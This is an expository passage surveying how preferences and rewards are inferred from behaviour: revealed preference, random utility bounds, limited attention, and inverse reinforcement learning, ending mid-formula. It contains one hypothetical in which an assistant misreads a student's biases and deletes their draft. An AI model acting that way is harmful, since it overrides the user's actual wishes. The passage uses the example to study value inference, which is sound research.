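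Tsakas's method uses ordinary bets, but on an additional event. Suppose the paralysed man joins a drug trial, and his wife knows that he has a 50% chance of getting the drug but not whether he got it. The method assumes that once she knows whether he has recovered, she doesn't care which treatment he had. Bets on the treatment that count only if he recovers then reveal her probability that a recovered husband had the drug. Call this a, and let b be the corresponding probability if he stays paralysed. Her overall probability of recovery, P, has to satisfy

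½ = aP + b(1 − P).

If her bets show that a is 75% and b is 43.75%, P must be 20%. A quarter of that 20% falls in the placebo half of the trial, so her probability of recovery without the drug is 5% ÷ 50%, or 10%. The method therefore recovers her belief of 10%, which Savage's convention turned into 90%.

The method works only if she thinks the drug makes a difference, since otherwise a and b are equal. It also replaces one assumption about values with another. If money were worth more to her after a recovery due to the drug, her bets on the treatment would again reflect both her beliefs and her values. Tsakas defends the method by arguing that people can judge the new assumption more easily. It is much more plausible that a wife doesn't care which pill worked than that she doesn't care whether her husband can walk.

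### Preferences between options nobody can offer

People care about many things they can't choose, such as the weather. Someone may prefer that a distant war had never started, or think it better to be Ana with soup than Ben with salad, but neither preference corresponds to a possible choice.

Economic theory sometimes needs a person's preferences between outcomes they never choose between. The philosopher Daniel Hausman points to games in which one player moves first and another then decides between the remaining outcomes. The first player's best move depends on how that player ranks those outcomes, even though only the second player chooses between them.

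The philosopher John Broome found preferences of this kind behind an apparent inconsistency. In his example, Maurice's three choices form a loop. He would rather visit Rome than go mountaineering, because mountains frighten him, and he would rather stay at home than visit Rome, because sightseeing bores him. But he would rather go mountaineering than stay at home, because turning down the mountains to stay at home would be cowardly.

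Maurice can reply that he has four options in mind, since staying at home after turning down Rome is different from staying at home after turning down the mountains. Describing the options this way removes the loop. But he now needs a preference between the two ways of staying at home, and nobody can offer him that choice, because if he stays at home when he could have gone to the mountains, he has turned down the mountains, whatever else was available.

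### How finely to describe an option

Amartya Sen's *Internal Consistency of Choice* (1993) contains similar cases. A guest politely leaves the last apple, but takes one when there are two. Another person accepts an invitation to tea instead of going home, but goes home when the host offers tea or cocaine, because the visitor has learned something about the host from the offer. Sen concludes that nobody can judge whether choices are consistent without considering what the person is trying to do.

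Finer descriptions make all these choices consistent, but the observer can then predict less. Take Ana's three lunches and the fourth on which she chose curry over soup, contradicting the others. Suppose the observer distinguishes soup beside salad from soup beside curry, and does the same for every other lunch. Her four choices then involve eight different options. Each option appears only once, so no two comparisons can form a chain, and there is no loop. Any record of choices described this way would be consistent. But without chains, the observer can't predict anything about a menu that Ana hasn't faced.

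Broome's answer is to treat two descriptions as different options only if it would be rational to prefer one to the other. Cowardice might justify Maurice's distinction, but the day of the week would rarely justify distinguishing between two bowls of soup. The observer then needs a view about which preferences are rational, and the choices don't supply it. An observer can instead settle the descriptions before looking at the choices. This keeps the theory testable, but the descriptions become another assumption, and a failed test may mean only that they were wrong.

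How we describe a choice also determines what it reveals. In an example from *Private and Public Preferences*, somebody joins a riot against the government. Joining reveals that the person would rather riot than not, which is true by definition if preferences are whatever people's actions reveal. It doesn't reveal a wish for a new government, because the person may have thought it dangerous not to join.

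### Choice patterns or mental states

These problems bear on a long-running dispute over whether a preference is only a pattern in what someone chooses or would choose, or a state of mind that helps cause those choices.

The economists Faruk Gul and Wolfgang Pesendorfer defended a strict version of the first view in 2008. They argued that only choices count as evidence for an economic theory, and that two theories that imply the same choices are the same theory. The four rows of Hugo's table would then all state the same theory, and asking which is true would make no sense.

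Dietrich and List reply that this confuses a theory's evidence with its content. Archaeologists use pots as evidence, but their theories are about how people lived. They also see no reason why choices should always be the only evidence, since other sciences have learned to observe things that once seemed purely theoretical. On Dietrich and List's view, the rows describe different states of mind, and evidence other than bets might show which one is Hugo's.

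Sen argued in 1973 that economists were too pessimistic about learning from what people say and too optimistic about learning from what they do. Hausman adds that we can infer people's preferences from their choices only if we also know their beliefs. If Ana takes the salad because she wrongly thinks the soup has run out, her choice doesn't show that she prefers salad to soup. Hausman defines a preference as a person's overall comparison of two alternatives, taking into account everything the person considers relevant.

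Thoma (2020), in *In defence of revealed preference theory*, accepts part of this criticism. She argues that an economist has to consider the person's mind when describing the options, but can still treat the preference as a pattern in choices between them. Ana, for example, would be choosing from the lunches she thinks are available. This deals with the mistaken salad and probably with Maurice, although the economist must then do much of the interpretation when listing the options.

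Another objection is that a pattern in choices can't explain those choices. "She took the soup because she prefers it" would mean only that she took it because she takes it. Vredenburgh (2020), in *A unificationist defence of revealed preferences*, answers that an explanation can work by bringing many separate facts under one pattern, even if it doesn't identify their cause. A single ranking does this for many choices.

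The two views may also be less distinct than they look. Dietrich and List are functionalists, who think of mental states in terms of what those states do. *Functionalism and the role of psychology in economics* argues that claims about mental states reduce to claims about how a person would respond to different inputs. Beck (2024), in *The Specter of Revealed Preference Theory*, is nonetheless surprised that the theory has survived so much criticism.

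The dispute hardly matters for predicting Hugo's bets, but it matters a great deal to anyone who wants to know how likely he thinks rain is. Baccelli argues that economics can't avoid questions about people's beliefs, because many of its results depend on assumptions about them, such as that everyone starts with the same ones.

### What people say they would choose

Stated preferences are people's answers to questions about what they would do. Researchers can ask about policies that don't exist yet and vary one feature at a time. But people often do something different from what they said they would, which is called hypothetical bias.

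Méango, Henry and colleagues (2025), in *Combining stated and revealed preferences, matched and unmatched*, use people's predictions of their own choices without assuming that the predictions are accurate. If one job-seeker reports a 90% chance of accepting every job and another reports 90% for well-paid jobs and 10% for the rest, the two differ in how much they care about pay, even if both exaggerate. Researchers can therefore use the predictions to group people by characteristics they can't observe directly, then compare the actual choices of similar people.

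Suppose a researcher wants to know how much poor health causes people to stop working, and in this invented example half the people in the data are in poor health. People who would want to stop regardless of their health may also have worse health.

| What people said earlier | Share of those in poor health | Of these, out of work | Share of those in good health | Of these, out of work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
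| they would keep working | 20% | 20% | 80% | 10% |
| they would stop | 80% | 60% | 20% | 50% |

Overall, 52% of people in poor health are out of work, compared with 18% of those in good health, a gap of 34 percentage points. Among people who gave the same answer, the gap is 10 points. If the answers capture every hidden difference that affects both health and work, poor health raises the share of people out of work by 10 points.

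Often the answers come from one survey and the choices from another, and the researcher cannot match the respondents. The researcher then knows the shares in the table and the totals of 52% and 18%, but not the figures for each group, so the effect is only partially identified. In this example, it could be anything from a reduction of 12.5 points to an increase of 58.75 points. Méango and colleagues derive such bounds for the general case and show how further information can narrow them.

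One application of the method uses the US Health and Retirement Study, which in 2016 asked some people under 65 how likely they were to be working in two years' time if their health was good or poor. Their answers imply that poor health raises the chance of being out of work by about 24 percentage points. Their actual health and employment in 2018 point to a smaller effect, and that estimate barely changes when the answers are used to adjust for hidden differences between people. Hypothetical bias therefore seems to matter more here than those differences, provided that the answers capture them.

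Méango and colleagues could detect the bias because the respondents later faced the situation they had been asked about. Hugo will never have to choose between "rain and one coin" and "dry and three coins", so an observer who relies on his answer can't check it against a choice.

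## When choices contradict one another

Ana took soup over salad on Monday and salad over curry on Tuesday. If she takes curry over soup on Thursday, her choices form a loop, and no single ranking of the three dishes fits them. To predict what she would take on Friday, when the canteen serves all three, an observer needs to know why the loop arose.

### Several explanations for one loop

Ana may have made a mistake in one of the three choices in the loop. Removing any one of them leaves a consistent record, but each removal implies a different favourite. Her taste may have changed, or it may vary from day to day. She may have overlooked the soup on Thursday. Or the canteen may promote one dish each day, and she always takes it.

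| Explanation | What Ana prefers | What she takes on Friday |
|---|---|---|
| Monday was a slip | salad, then curry, then soup | salad |
| Tuesday was a slip | curry, then soup, then salad | curry |
| Thursday was a slip | soup, then salad, then curry | soup |
| her taste changed on Thursday | curry over soup, with salad now unknown | curry or salad |
| her ranking varies from day to day | several rankings, each on some days | any of them, with some probability |
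| she overlooked the soup on Thursday | soup, then salad, then curry | soup, if she notices it |
| she always takes the promoted dish | unknown | whatever the canteen promotes |

More choices can separate some of these explanations. Mistakes produce scattered contradictions, while someone with two preferences keeps contradicting themselves in the same way. Liang (2016), in *Inference of Preference Heterogeneity from Choice Data*, illustrates this with restaurants that offer up to ten main dishes and sometimes frog legs. Customers never order the frog legs, but they take them as a sign of a skilled chef and then prefer dishes that are hard to cook. When the menu has no frog legs, they prefer easy dishes. They sometimes make mistakes with either kind of menu.

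One ranking accounts for 47% of these customers' choices, two rankings for 93%, and three for 96%. The small gain from a third ranking suggests two real preferences and some noise. An observer who allowed only one ranking would treat more than half the choices as mistakes, while explaining every choice would take six rankings. Liang's method assigns a penalty to each ranking and each unexplained choice, then picks the combination with the lowest total penalty. With enough data, it very probably finds the right number of preferences if the preferences differ enough, mistakes are rare enough, and the observer sets the penalties in the right range.

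### Measuring a contradiction in money

If the record consists of purchases, the observer can work out how much money a contradiction involves. Iris buys blue and yellow paint at the prices Carla faced.

| Day | Prices | Iris buys | She spends | Cost of the other day's bundle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monday | (1, 2) | (1, 2.5) | 6 | 5.70 |
| Tuesday | (2, 1) | (2.1, 1.8) | 6 | 4.50 |

On each day she could have bought the other day's bundle for less than she spent, so her choices imply that she strictly prefers each bundle to the other, which violates GARP.

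Afriat's efficiency index, which he proposed in the early 1970s, measures how far the observer must relax the test before she passes. As *Does Anxiety Improve Economic Decision-Making?* (2026) defines it, the observer picks a number e between 0 and 1 and infers that bundle t ranks at least as high as bundle s only if

cost of bundle s at prices t ≤ e × cost of bundle t at prices t.

Lowering e removes comparisons. The index is the highest level below which the record always passes GARP. Monday's comparison holds only if e is at least 5.70/6 = 0.95, and Tuesday's only if e is at least 4.50/6 = 0.75. The loop breaks once e falls below 0.95, so Iris's index is 0.95, as if she had wasted 5% of her budget.

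Below 0.95, only Tuesday's comparison remains, and it ranks Tuesday's bundle above Monday's. She wasted 0.30 coins on Monday if she prefers Tuesday's bundle, or 1.50 coins on Tuesday if she prefers Monday's. The index is based on the explanation with less waste, although people can make expensive mistakes too. An observer who excuses 5% waste in observed choices should also allow for it in forecasts, which makes the forecasts wider.

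Iris's choices look different on other indices. *How General Are Measures of Choice Consistency?* (2025) compares several of them. The Houtman–Maks index is the largest share of choices that are consistent with one another, which for Iris is one purchase in two. The money pump index measures how much a trader could take from her by exploiting the contradiction. For Iris this is 0.30 + 1.50 = 1.80 coins, or 15% of what she spent.

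Afriat's index can also miss a violation altogether, as *Revealed Rationality* (2026) notes. Suppose Iris had bought (2, 2) on Tuesday, a bundle that cost exactly six coins at Monday's prices. She would still violate GARP, but any e below 1 would remove Monday's comparison, so her index would be 1.

### When rankings vary

A record that pools many people's choices can contain a loop even if each person is consistent. For example, 60% of the canteen's customers might take soup over salad, 60% salad over curry, and 60% curry over soup. A random utility model assumes that each choice is the highest-ranked option on the menu, according to a ranking drawn from a distribution that is the same for every menu. The distribution can describe different people or one person whose ranking varies.

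Manski's *Partial Identification of Counterfactual Choice Probabilities* (2007) shows how to predict unobserved choices without assuming anything about the shape of the distribution of preferences. Three dishes can be ranked in six ways without ties, and an unknown share of customers holds each ranking. Every observed menu gives an equation. If 60% of customers choose soup when offered soup or salad, the shares of the three rankings that put soup above salad must add up to 60%. To predict how many customers would choose soup if all three dishes were available, we find the smallest and largest total share of the two rankings that put soup first, subject to these equations. This is a linear programme, the problem of maximising or minimising a sum subject to linear conditions.

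| Ranking | Share when the fewest take soup | Share when the most take soup |
|---|---|---|
| soup, salad, curry | 20% | 20% |
| soup, curry, salad | 0% | 20% |
| salad, soup, curry | 20% | 0% |
| salad, curry, soup | 20% | 40% |
| curry, soup, salad | 40% | 20% |
| curry, salad, soup | 0% | 0% |

Both columns match the observed shares, and between 20% and 40% of customers would take soup. Without the choices between salad and curry, the lower bound would be zero.

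The model can also fail to fit the data. A ranking can agree with at most two of the three comparisons in the loop, so the three shares can add up to at most 200%. If each share had been 70%, no distribution of rankings would have fitted them.

*Nonparametric Counterfactuals in Random Utility Models* (Kitamura and Stoye, 2019) extends the method to purchases. Suppose that many buyers each have six coins to spend on paint, and at Monday's prices 30% of them buy less than two litres of blue. At Tuesday's prices their bundles would have cost less than six coins. If one of these buyers bought more than two litres of blue on Tuesday, that bundle would have cost less than six coins on Monday, and the buyer would violate GARP. So at most 70% of buyers would buy more than two litres on Tuesday. Six coins buy at most three litres of blue that day, so the average amount of blue bought is at most 0.7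 × 3 + 0.3 × 2 = 2.7 litres. Kitamura and Stoye prove that bounds of this kind can't be improved without further information.

Manski's method requires people's preferences to be independent of the menus they face. This fails if, for example, a canteen serves curry on the days when curry lovers come in. *Random Utility Model with Endogenously Assigned Menus* (2026) derives bounds that do not require this independence. In its example, the data still determine exactly what share of people prefer each option in one pair. But on a menu of three, the lower bound for one option is zero, because everyone who likes it best might have been given other menus. The bounds also require preferences to be transitive. *Nonparametric Analysis of Random Utility Models Robust to Nontransitive Preferences* (2024) drops that assumption, but its bounds are less informative.

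Kitamura and Stoye treat the observed shares as exact, but in practice researchers estimate them from samples. A tiny change in the shares can change which mixture of rankings gives the upper or lower bound, and the usual confidence intervals can fail where this happens. *Semiparametric inference on identification sets in choice modeling* (Scheid, Wan and colleagues, 2026) gives conditions under which the estimated bounds have approximately normal errors. Khandamiryan and Semenova (2026) use data on people's characteristics when estimating bounds of this type. *Inference on Linear Programs via Feasibility Testing* (2026) applies a test of such bounds to business subsidies. If the test rejects the hypothesis that the lower bound on a subsidy's effect is zero or less, researchers can conclude that the subsidy raises firms' average value in the long run, whichever of the payoffs consistent with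 the data is correct.

Researchers often avoid wide bounds by assuming a formula. Scheid and colleagues recall a standard warning about one such formula, the multinomial logit. Half the travellers in a city drive and half take a blue bus. The city then adds red buses that are otherwise identical. The logit predicts that a third of travellers will choose each option, so the share who drive falls from a half to a third. Random utility alone implies only that between none and half of the travellers will drive, but this range includes the sensible answer of one half.

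### Options people overlook

Ana may sometimes overlook dishes, but an observer who allows any pattern of attention can't learn anything about her preferences from her choices. Cheung, Lin and Sheu point out in *Revealed Attentional Interference* (2026) that any choices then fit any preference, because the person may have noticed only the option they took.

In 2012 Yusufcan Masatlioglu, Daisuke Nakajima and Erkut Ozbay proposed the mild restriction that removing an option somebody overlooks doesn't change what else they notice. Suppose Ana chooses curry on Thursday from soup and curry, then soup on Friday from soup, salad and curry. If she had overlooked the salad on Friday, she would have noticed the same dishes on both days and made the same choice. She must therefore have noticed the salad and preferred the soup. Under this restriction, her choices from pairs of dishes reveal nothing by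 themselves, since she may have noticed only one dish each time. Her reversal between Thursday and Friday, which contradicts ordinary preference maximisation, reveals that she prefers soup to salad, but not how she ranks soup and curry.

Kashaev and Aguiar (2021), in *A Random Attention and Utility Model*, combine random attention with random rankings. They assume that the distribution of rankings is the same for every menu, and that adding options to a menu never makes people with a given ranking more likely to consider exactly the same set of options. They prove that either assumption alone can fit any choices, but that some choices contradict the two together.

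To see how they also allow predictions, suppose that nobody takes salad when the canteen serves only soup and salad, but 20% of customers take it when curry is available too. Nobody notices only the salad on the short menu, since they would then have taken it, so nobody notices only the salad on the long menu either. These 20% can't have considered just soup and salad, because some customers would then have done the same on the short menu and taken the salad. They must have noticed the curry and still chosen salad, so at least 20% of customers prefer salad to curry.

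Cheung and colleagues add signs and advertisements that the observer can see. Suppose that a sign promotes soup on 80% of days, and a customer whose favourite is soup takes it on only 20% of days. Whenever the sign makes this customer consider soup, the customer takes it, so the sign can have this effect on at most a quarter of the days it promotes soup. The calculation depends on soup being the favourite. A positive lower limit on the sign's influence requires a further assumption, like Kashaev and Aguiar's, about how attention changes with the menu. In simulations, Cheung and colleagues' method could reject many wrong preferences even with limited data.

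### How long the choice takes

The option a person chooses more often doesn't necessarily have the higher average utility. Suppose Ana's utility from soup is 1 higher than from salad on 60% of days and 2 lower on the other 40%. She chooses soup more often, but her average utility from salad is higher by 0.2. To rule this out, economists usually assume a particular distribution for the unobserved random part of utility.

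Alós-Ferrer, Fehr and Netzer (2018), in *Time Will Tell*, use response times instead. Experiments have found repeatedly that people decide faster when one option is much better than the other. In the example, Ana would therefore take salad quickly and soup slowly. The observer can reject this explanation if her salad choices aren't much faster. If she takes soup with probability p, the condition is that for every time t,

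share of salad choices made by t ≤ p ÷ (1 − p) × share of soup choices made by t.

Ana must have chosen soup at least as often as salad within every time limit the observer could set. If she has, soup's average utility is at least as high as salad's, whatever the distribution of the random part.

Under the additional assumption that the random part is symmetric, response times also predict choices between options that Ana has never compared. Suppose she takes soup 80% of the time, whether the alternative is salad or curry. Alós-Ferrer and colleagues prove that the observer can then rank salad and curry by comparing a certain percentile of the times for her soup choices in each pair. To find the percentile, the observer divides the share of choices that went against soup by the share that went to soup, which here gives the 25th (0.2 ÷ 0.8 = 0.25). If that percentile is three seconds against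 salad and two seconds against curry, salad is closer to soup in utility, so she prefers salad to curry. If the random part also has the same distribution for every pair, the observer can calculate how often she would take salad over curry.

The method relies on people taking longer over hard choices. It tolerates independent disturbances, such as interruptions, but could fail if one dish takes longer to choose for another reason, such as a longer description.

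### Ranking only what choices never contradict

In 2009, the economists Douglas Bernheim and Antonio Rangel proposed a way to judge people's welfare without explaining why their choices conflict. Their approach ranks one option strictly above another if the person never chooses the second when the first is available. If the person's choices between two options conflict, the approach leaves those options unranked.

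With Friday's choice included, soup ranks above salad, because Ana never took salad when there was soup. Salad ranks above curry, because she never took curry when there was salad. But soup doesn't rank above curry, or curry above soup, because she took curry over soup on Thursday and soup over curry on Friday. The ranking is therefore not transitive. If the record covers every menu, the ranking can't contain a loop, because a person offered only the options in the loop would have to choose one of them, and that option could not then rank below any of the others. On Friday's menu, soup is the only dish with nothing ranked above it, so a canteen that wanted to serve Ana well would give her soup.

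Bernheim and Rangel also let the observer discard choices if there is separate evidence that the person misunderstood the options. Their example is American visitors to Britain who look the wrong way before stepping into the road. If somebody could show that the soup was out of sight on Thursday, soup would rank above curry too.

This approach makes few assumptions and often leaves many options unranked. It also treats a mistake someone always makes as a preference, unless other evidence reveals the mistake. It does not predict whether Ana will take soup or curry the next time she is offered both.

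### Separating values from the way people act on them

All these methods assume something about how people turn what they want into what they do. In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) ask whether an observer could learn this process from behaviour too, along with the preferences. They describe a person by a reward function, which assigns a value to each action in each situation, and a planner, the procedure that turns a reward function into behaviour. The planner includes all the person's biases.

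Suppose the observer already knows what Ana would do in every possible situation. Each row of this table would produce exactly that behaviour.

| Reward function | Planner | How to help Ana |
|---|---|---|
| the lunches she enjoys | pursues the reward, with ordinary human biases | help her get those lunches more often |
| the negative of that | does the opposite of what the first planner would do | give her the lunches she enjoys least |
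| 0 for everything | produces her behaviour whatever the reward | nothing makes any difference |
| 1 for whatever she does, 0 for anything else | maximises the reward perfectly | let her carry on |
| −1 for whatever she does, 0 for anything else | minimises the reward perfectly | stop her doing what she does |

More generally, any reward function is compatible with Ana's behaviour, because some planner ignores the reward and behaves as she does. Someone who tried to help her without assuming anything about her planner could do great harm, because whatever they did, the loss under some reward function would be at least half the largest possible.

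Invariance axioms don't solve this problem. If a ranking stays the same when both options are delayed, so does its reverse. Assuming that more of every good is better does rule out the reverse, but that assumption about what people want comes from the observer rather than the data.

As with Hugo's bets, the rival explanations all give the same predictions. But which one is right matters to anyone who wants to act on Ana's behalf, especially in ways she couldn't manage herself.

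### Whether the simplest explanation is the right one

When several explanations fit the data, scientists often prefer the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes the planner and the reward function.

Adding an instruction to apply the planner to the reward turns a program for any pair in the table into a program for Ana's behaviour. A few more instructions turn that into a program for any of the last three rows. The shortest programs for these three rows are therefore never much longer than the shortest program for any pair that fits her behaviour. The program for the second row is about as long as the program for the first, because it only adds minus signs.

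The first row is probably much longer than the last three because it has to record how strong each of her biases is. In one experiment, thinking about the last digits of their social security number changed how much people would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that such details need a lot of information that behaviour alone doesn't supply, since people disagree about which behaviour is irrational. They offer this part of their argument as a conjecture.

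A weak point of the argument is that it depends on the choice of programming language. Armstrong and Mindermann concede that in a suitably designed language, the sensible pair would be the shortest. They reply that in any reasonable language, operations such as adding a minus sign are short, but nobody has settled what makes a language reasonable.

Even a short addition can matter, because in the standard formal version of the principle each extra bit of program halves an explanation's probability. If the minus signs added ten bits, the first row would be about a thousand times as probable as the second. Simplicity might then rule out the reversed values, but if the conjecture is right, it would still favour the last three rows over the first. Armstrong and Mindermann find that also counting a program's running time doesn't help. More observations can't change these odds either, because,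 as *Strong implication of preference uncertainty* explains, the relative probability of two theories never changes if they make the same predictions.

### Assumptions and evidence that go beyond behaviour

People often agree about what somebody else wants and where that person is going wrong. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share assumptions they didn't learn from observation, and hope that a few of these would be enough to infer the rest.

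One obvious assumption is that people usually choose well. The estimator that picks the preference with the fewest disagreements with observed choices relies on it. This assumption rules out the possibility that people always choose what they least prefer, but it gives wrong answers when mistakes are systematic. In *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019) describe a student who starts a paper a month before the deadline, expecting it to take two weeks, and misses the deadline because they underestimated the work. An observer who instead attributed the delay to a weakness for immediate rewards might infer that the student enjoys long nights of writing. An assistant that believed this might delete the draft so that the student could write it again.

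How a person reaches a choice is also evidence of what they want. In an example from Armstrong and Mindermann, Alice is playing poker against Bob and has a very strong hand. Bob can beat it only with two particular cards, but he has been playing as if he had them. Alice calls his bet. She may want money and think she will win, or she may want to flatter Bob and think she will lose. For this hand, the two reward functions are exact negatives of each other. An observer who could see how Alice decides could tell them apart, because a money-seeker works out the odds from the cards and calls when she is likely to win, while a flatterer reads Bob's manner and calls when she is likely to lose. This works only if the observer can tell which part of her thinking represents "likely to win", and nothing in a human brain is labelled that way.

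### Learning biases from examples

Shah and colleagues tested whether a computer could learn a person's biases along with the rewards. They simulated agents moving around small grids in which seven squares carried rewards or penalties. Some agents planned perfectly, and others were short-sighted, overconfident, underconfident or tempted by nearby rewards. Each type also had a version that acted with random noise. The researchers trained a neural network to imitate the agents' planning, then used it to infer the rewards from the agents' behaviour.

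They got around Armstrong and Mindermann's result in two ways. In one, the network learned from 7,000 examples with known rewards before inferring the rewards in 1,000 others. In the other, it had no examples with known rewards, but was first trained to imitate a perfect planner and then adjusted from there. The table shows how much of the available reward a perfect planner would collect if it used the inferred rewards, averaged over all types of agent.

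| Method | Share of the maximum reward |
|---|---|
| learn the planner from known rewards | 89.5% |
| start from a perfect planner and adjust it | 86.4% |
| assume noisy but unbiased planning | 79.7% |
| assume perfect planning | 67.0% |
| learn planner and rewards together from scratch | 2.6% |

The last method illustrates Armstrong and Mindermann's argument. When the agents planned perfectly, it learned almost nothing about what they wanted but still predicted 72.4% of their actions on grids with the same rewards but different walls, compared with 63.6% for the version that started from a perfect planner.

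When agents planned perfectly, the flexible network that learned from known rewards recovered 86.9% of the reward, compared with 98.1% for an exact model of their planning. Shah and colleagues concluded that methods would need a middle ground between learning everything from data and building in known biases. A bias can even help an observer who understands it. In an example from *Human irrationality* (Chan, Critch and Dragan, 2021), a rational agent always moves away from a dangerous hole, whatever the rewards beyond it. An optimistic agent takes the risk and heads for the larger reward, which shows the observer where that reward is.

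Schwarzer, Schneider and colleagues (2025), in *Supervised Reward Inference*, drop the model of planning and train a network to infer rewards directly from behaviour, again using examples with known rewards. On Shah and colleagues' grids, this method recovered nearly all of the reward for every type of agent. In a simulated robotics task, the demonstrations showed an arm reaching towards the place where an object should go, without picking the object up. A robot trained on the inferred rewards covered 82% of the distance to the goal on average, compared with 90% for one trained on the true rewards.

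The method can work even when behaviour is consistently wrong. If an arm always reaches for the mirror image of its goal, a network that has seen enough examples can infer the goal. But the people or robots studied later must behave in the same way as those in the examples, and somebody must know the true rewards in the examples. In a simulation, the researchers set the rewards themselves. To use the method on Ana, they would need examples where they already knew what she wanted.

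## Inferring rewards from actions over time

Many choices change what somebody can do next. Ana's lunch on Monday has no effect on what the canteen serves on Tuesday, but a driver who joins a motorway can't leave before the next exit. An observer of such behaviour has to work out whether the agent took an action for its own sake or for what it made possible later.

Machine-learning researchers call this problem inverse reinforcement learning. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a program receives numerical rewards and learns to collect as much reward as possible. In the inverse problem, the reward is inferred from observed behaviour. *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000), by Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell, was an early and influential treatment.

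In *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Skalse and Abate (2022) compare inferring rewards from actions to revealed preference and give two reasons for doing it. One is to make a machine copy an expert, for which any reward that leads to the right behaviour will do. The other is to learn the expert's aims, which requires finding the expert's own reward. In *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021) note that a reward that merely fits the observed behaviour may not predict what the agent would do in a changed environment. They cite the economist Robert Lucas, who warned in 1976 that people's decision rules change when government policy changes.

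### Two buses

Suppose Jonas wakes up every morning either in town or at the beach, and takes a red or blue bus. Wherever he gets on, the red bus ends at the beach and the blue bus ends in town. An observer who knows the routes sees him take the red bus every day.

Researchers model such a situation as a Markov decision process, which has these parts:

- states, the situations the agent can be in (town and beach)
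- actions, the things it can do (red bus and blue bus)
- transition probabilities, the chance of each next state given the current state and action (here always 0 or 1)
- a reward for each step, which may depend on the state s, the action a and the next state s′
- a discount factor γ between 0 and 1, which multiplies a reward once for every step of delay

A policy gives the agent's action in every state, or the probability of each action if the agent's choice sometimes varies. An optimal policy maximizes the expected sum of discounted rewards. The observer usually knows everything except the reward. For Jonas, let the discount factor γ be 0.5, so a reward tomorrow counts half as much as the same reward today.

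### When a policy is optimal

Ng and Russell began with rewards that depend only on the state. Write R for the list of these rewards, P_π for the table of transition probabilities under the observed policy, and P_a for the table if the agent always took action a. As Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, restate the theorem, the policy is optimal exactly when, for every action a and in every state,

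(P_π − P_a)(I − γP_π)⁻¹R ≥ 0.

Here I is the identity matrix, and (I − γP_π)⁻¹R lists the value of each state, which is the total discounted reward from starting there and following the policy forever. The condition therefore requires the observed action to lead to next states that are at least as valuable, on average, as those any other action would lead to.

The red bus leads to the beach and the blue bus to town. If Jonas always takes the red bus, a morning at the beach has a value of 2R(beach), and a morning in town has a value of R(town) + R(beach). Always taking the red bus is therefore optimal exactly when R(beach) ≥ R(town). If the bus company swapped the two routes, the blue bus would be optimal under every such reward. This counterfactual prediction is weak, because a reward of 0 in both places also satisfies the condition. Any behaviour is optimal for an agent with that reward,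 just as total indifference rationalises any list of purchases. Amin and Singh point out that no further observations of behaviour can rule this reward out.

Ng and Russell suggested a way to pick one reward from the many that fit the observed actions. *On the Correctness and Sample Complexity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Komanduru and Honorio, 2019) describes the method. The observer caps the size of every reward, then chooses the rewards that maximise the total margin by which the observed actions beat the next best ones, minus a penalty for large rewards. With a cap of 10 and a penalty weight of 1, the method gives Jonas a reward of 10 at the beach and −10 in town. With a penalty weight of 3, it gives 0 for both. Jonas behaves the same way in both cases, so the difference comes entirely from the penalty weight.

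### Two rewards, one policy

If the reward may also depend on which bus Jonas takes, the observer can no longer predict what he would do after a swap of routes. Compare two rewards:

- the beach reward, which gives 2 for each morning at the beach, whichever bus he then takes
- the red-bus reward, which gives 1 for each ride on the red bus, wherever he gets on

The next table shows the total discounted reward from taking each bus once and choosing optimally from then on.

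| Where he wakes up, and which bus he takes | Beach reward, old routes | Beach reward, swapped routes | Red-bus reward, either way |
|---|---|---|---|
| town, red | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| town, blue | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| beach, red | 4 | 3 | 2 |
| beach, blue | 3 | 4 | 1 |

On the old routes, the red bus is better by exactly 1 in both places under either reward, so Jonas's choices fit both rewards equally well, however long the observer watches him. After the swap, he takes the blue bus if he has the beach reward and stays with the red one if he has the red-bus reward.

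We can get from one reward to the other in two steps. The first is potential shaping, which Ng, Daishi Harada and Russell studied in *Policy invariance under reward transformations* (1999). It assigns a number Φ(s), called a potential, to every state and replaces the reward R with

R′(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s).

At each step, the agent gains γΦ(s′), the discounted potential of the state it enters, and loses Φ(s), the potential of the state it leaves. When it leaves s′ one step later, it loses Φ(s′), which discounting reduces to γΦ(s′), cancelling the earlier gain. Over the whole future, only the potential of the starting state remains, and no action can change it.

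With a potential of 2 for the beach and 0 for town, the beach reward becomes 1 for every trip that ends at the beach and 0 for every trip that ends in town. This new reward leaves Jonas's optimal policy unchanged, whatever the routes. Ng and colleagues prove that only potential shaping and multiplying the reward by a positive number are guaranteed to preserve optimal policies without further assumptions about the environment.

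The other step changes the reward only for trips that never happen on the old routes. Giving 1 for a red bus to town and 0 for a blue bus to the beach produces the red-bus reward. This is an example of what Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues call S′-redistribution in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2022). S′-redistribution can move reward between possible next states, as long as the average for each state and action stays the same, and can set the reward for impossible transitions to any value. Once the routes change, those freely set rewards are the ones that apply. Skalse and colleagues prove that for every state and action whose transition probabilities change, a reward that fits the old behaviour perfectly can have any average value in the new environment.

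These changes of reward differ from the transformations in an invariance axiom, which apply to options and rule out some preferences. Potential shaping changes the rewards used to describe an agent, not the options, and it rules out no preferences because it preserves the behaviour of every agent that maximises discounted reward. Like replacing a utility function u with au + b, it shows which descriptions the observer can't tell apart.

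### What mistakes add

Few agents always take the best action. A common assumption is that the agent is Boltzmann-rational, which means it takes better actions more often, with probabilities that depend on the gaps in value. Another is that the agent maximises causal entropy, which means it receives a bonus for keeping its actions random and accounts for this bonus when it plans. With the usual formulas and a noise setting of 1, Jonas takes the red bus 73% of the time under both assumptions if its value is 1 higher than the alternative's.

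Cao and colleagues describe every reward that fits such behaviour when the agent receives the bonus for randomness. If the observer knows the probability π(a|s) of each action in each state, the reward for taking action a in state s must be

f(s, a) = λ log π(a|s) − γ × (average of v at the next state) + v(s),

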